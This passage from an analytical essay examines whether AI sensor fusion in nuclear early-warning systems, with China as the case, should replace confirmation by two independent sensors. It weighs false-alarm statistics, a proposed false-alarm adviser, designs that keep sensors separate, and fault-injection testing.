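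Chinese proposals for preventing false alarms are also mostly technical. Researchers have suggested comparing several radar scans before accepting a detection, and have studied what causes false detections by infrared satellites. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, which could slow a response.

Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published work on fusing data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles, and some analysts hope AI will distinguish real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom suspect that China may prefer such methods to waiting for two separate confirmations.

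Richter and Tom caution that fusing data does not prove that a country has no two-sensor requirement, and that Chinese secrecy makes high confidence impossible. Chinese experts know about the danger of false alarms. An article in the *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automatic retaliation, and the retired colonel Zhou Bo argued in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation.

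They also list three signs that would point towards dual phenomenology:

- evidence that fused outputs only advise officers and do not form the basis for nuclear use
- separate assessments for each type of sensor, perhaps from what they call "dual algorithms"
- more discussion by Chinese leaders of false alarms in strategic warning

They found few of these signs in Chinese military publications.

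The research on fusion is the weakest part of their case. Engineers in a country with a strict two-sensor rule would also study fusion, as American proposals show. Work on recognising missiles could also serve missile defence. If 90 percent of countries without the rule and 70 percent of countries with it would publish such research, finding it would multiply the odds that China lacks the rule by only 1.3. Launch procedures are also unlikely to appear in technical journals.

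The emphasis on speed is better evidence, because waiting for a second sensor takes time. But it shows a preference rather than a procedure, and the praise for removing security measures concerned command and control, not warning sensors. Their conclusion is a reasonable guess about priorities, but it does not establish what a Chinese officer would do after a satellite reported a launch.

### The case that fusion reduces false alarms

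Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in one sensor and keep a system working if a sensor fails. There is also a mathematical reason to combine graded evidence instead of voting on yes-or-no decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) reports that combining the evidence performs better, although it needs more communication.

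Suppose each sensor reports an attack only when its score exceeds 5, and both score 4. A vote would indicate no attack, even though the combined score is 8, higher than the total in the misleading example. Fusion can also reject a false alarm that a vote would accept. If each sensor reports an attack when its score exceeds 2, scores of 2.5 and 2.2 produce two reports of an attack, but their total of 4.7 is below a combined threshold of 5.

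A joint model can also use clues that neither sensor provides alone. An infrared satellite might report a plume over one missile field while a radar tracks an object from somewhere else. Each report looks like a launch, but together they suggest two unrelated events. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, note that combining only final outputs can lose such interactions between sensors, although it makes the system more modular.

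These are strong reasons to use fusion for sorting ordinary detections, where engineers can count the errors, but weaker reasons to let it replace independent confirmation. A joint model could produce fewer false alarms in total and still be more vulnerable to the rare fault that imitates a full attack. Testing for that vulnerability would require 171 years of data. Engineers could replay old recordings instead of waiting, but even 50 years of recordings would supply less than a third of that.

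### An adviser that argues for a false alarm

Sankaran proposes using AI to search for evidence that a new alert is false. The early-warning system already processes data quickly, so Sankaran thinks AI would improve that processing only slightly but could do more to help decision-makers who fear starting a nuclear war by mistake. The algorithm would be trained on past false alarms and would use more than the technical data.

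This adviser is modeled on Petrov and Leonard Perroots, the American general who chose not to respond to the Soviet alert during Able Archer. Both acted partly on instinct, and Sankaran wants software to give such people reasons they can examine.

If an adviser always argued that the alarm was false, its conclusion would provide no evidence, because it would be the same during a real attack. The adviser's value would come from finding specific contradictions, such as a missile count that changed at random. Suppose it found one in 60 percent of false alarms and mistakenly found one in 5 percent of real attacks. Finding a contradiction would then divide the odds of an attack by 12. Finding none would multiply them by about 2.4, so even this adviser could make an attack look more likely.

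Training the adviser would be difficult. Only a handful of false alarms are well documented, with causes as different as a failed chip and sunlit clouds, and the next one may have a new cause. An enemy could also plant signs of a malfunction before a real attack. If engineers built the adviser from the same model as the fusion software, it might well make the same mistakes. The adviser would need different training data and direct access to the sensors' separate reports.

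### Designs that keep the sensors separate

| Design | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each sensor | One model's error does not directly affect the other | More computing, and less training data for each if engineers keep the data sets apart |
| Late combination with a minimum score for each sensor | One strong score cannot carry the verdict | More missed attacks, and some lost clues about how the data fit together |
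| Fusion as advice only | Two separate reports still decide whether an attack counts as confirmed | Time to check, and officers may follow the advice anyway |
| Visible provenance | Officers can see disagreement or missing data | A more crowded display and more training |
| Tests with one sensor falsified | Engineers can discover reliance on one sensor before using the model | A large test programme that covers only the faults they think of |

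De Zan and colleagues estimate that separate models needed about twice the computing of their early-fusion model. The extra computing matters on a small drone but hardly at all in a national warning centre. Separate training data would be harder to obtain, because real launches of unusual missiles are scarce. In the experiments of Gottschalk and colleagues, training networks on different data did the most to make their errors on the same images differ, but their accuracy also fell, from 91 to 90 percent on letters and from 72 to 66 percent on objects.

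Withholding each detector's verdict from the others may not make the final decision less accurate. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (2014) proves that when a decision requires every detector to agree, sharing yes-or-no verdicts between detectors does not improve it. The second detector's verdict matters only if the first has reported an attack, so engineers can set its threshold on that assumption. A warning centre could therefore hide the satellite verdict from the radar crew until they had made their own. The proof does not cover telling the crew where to point the radar, because a location contains more information than a yes or no.

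Advice-only fusion works best if the software can raise doubts about a warning but cannot supply the missing confirmation. It could rank tracks, flag a mismatch between a plume and a radar track, or run Sankaran's false-alarm check. Two sensors would still have to report the attack separately. Bad advice could lead officers to dismiss a warning of a real attack, so they would need to see the evidence behind each doubt.

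The most direct way to test whether a model depends on confirmation is to falsify one sensor's data. Engineers could feed the model a convincing recorded plume and data from a working radar that detects nothing, then reverse the roles. If the model reported a confirmed attack in either case, it would fail. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that tests with corrupted sensors reveal failures that tests on clean data may miss, and cites a benchmark in which robustness depended strongly on the fusion method.

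Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit for similar tests on cars. It simulates 94 faults in cameras, lidar and radar, each at four levels of severity, which makes 376 combinations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model fails no more than 1 percent of the time on each combination would take about 300 error-free trials per combination, or about 113,000 in all. A computer could run these quickly, but building realistic faults for satellites and warning radars would take much longer, and an enemy could choose a deception that the tests did not include.
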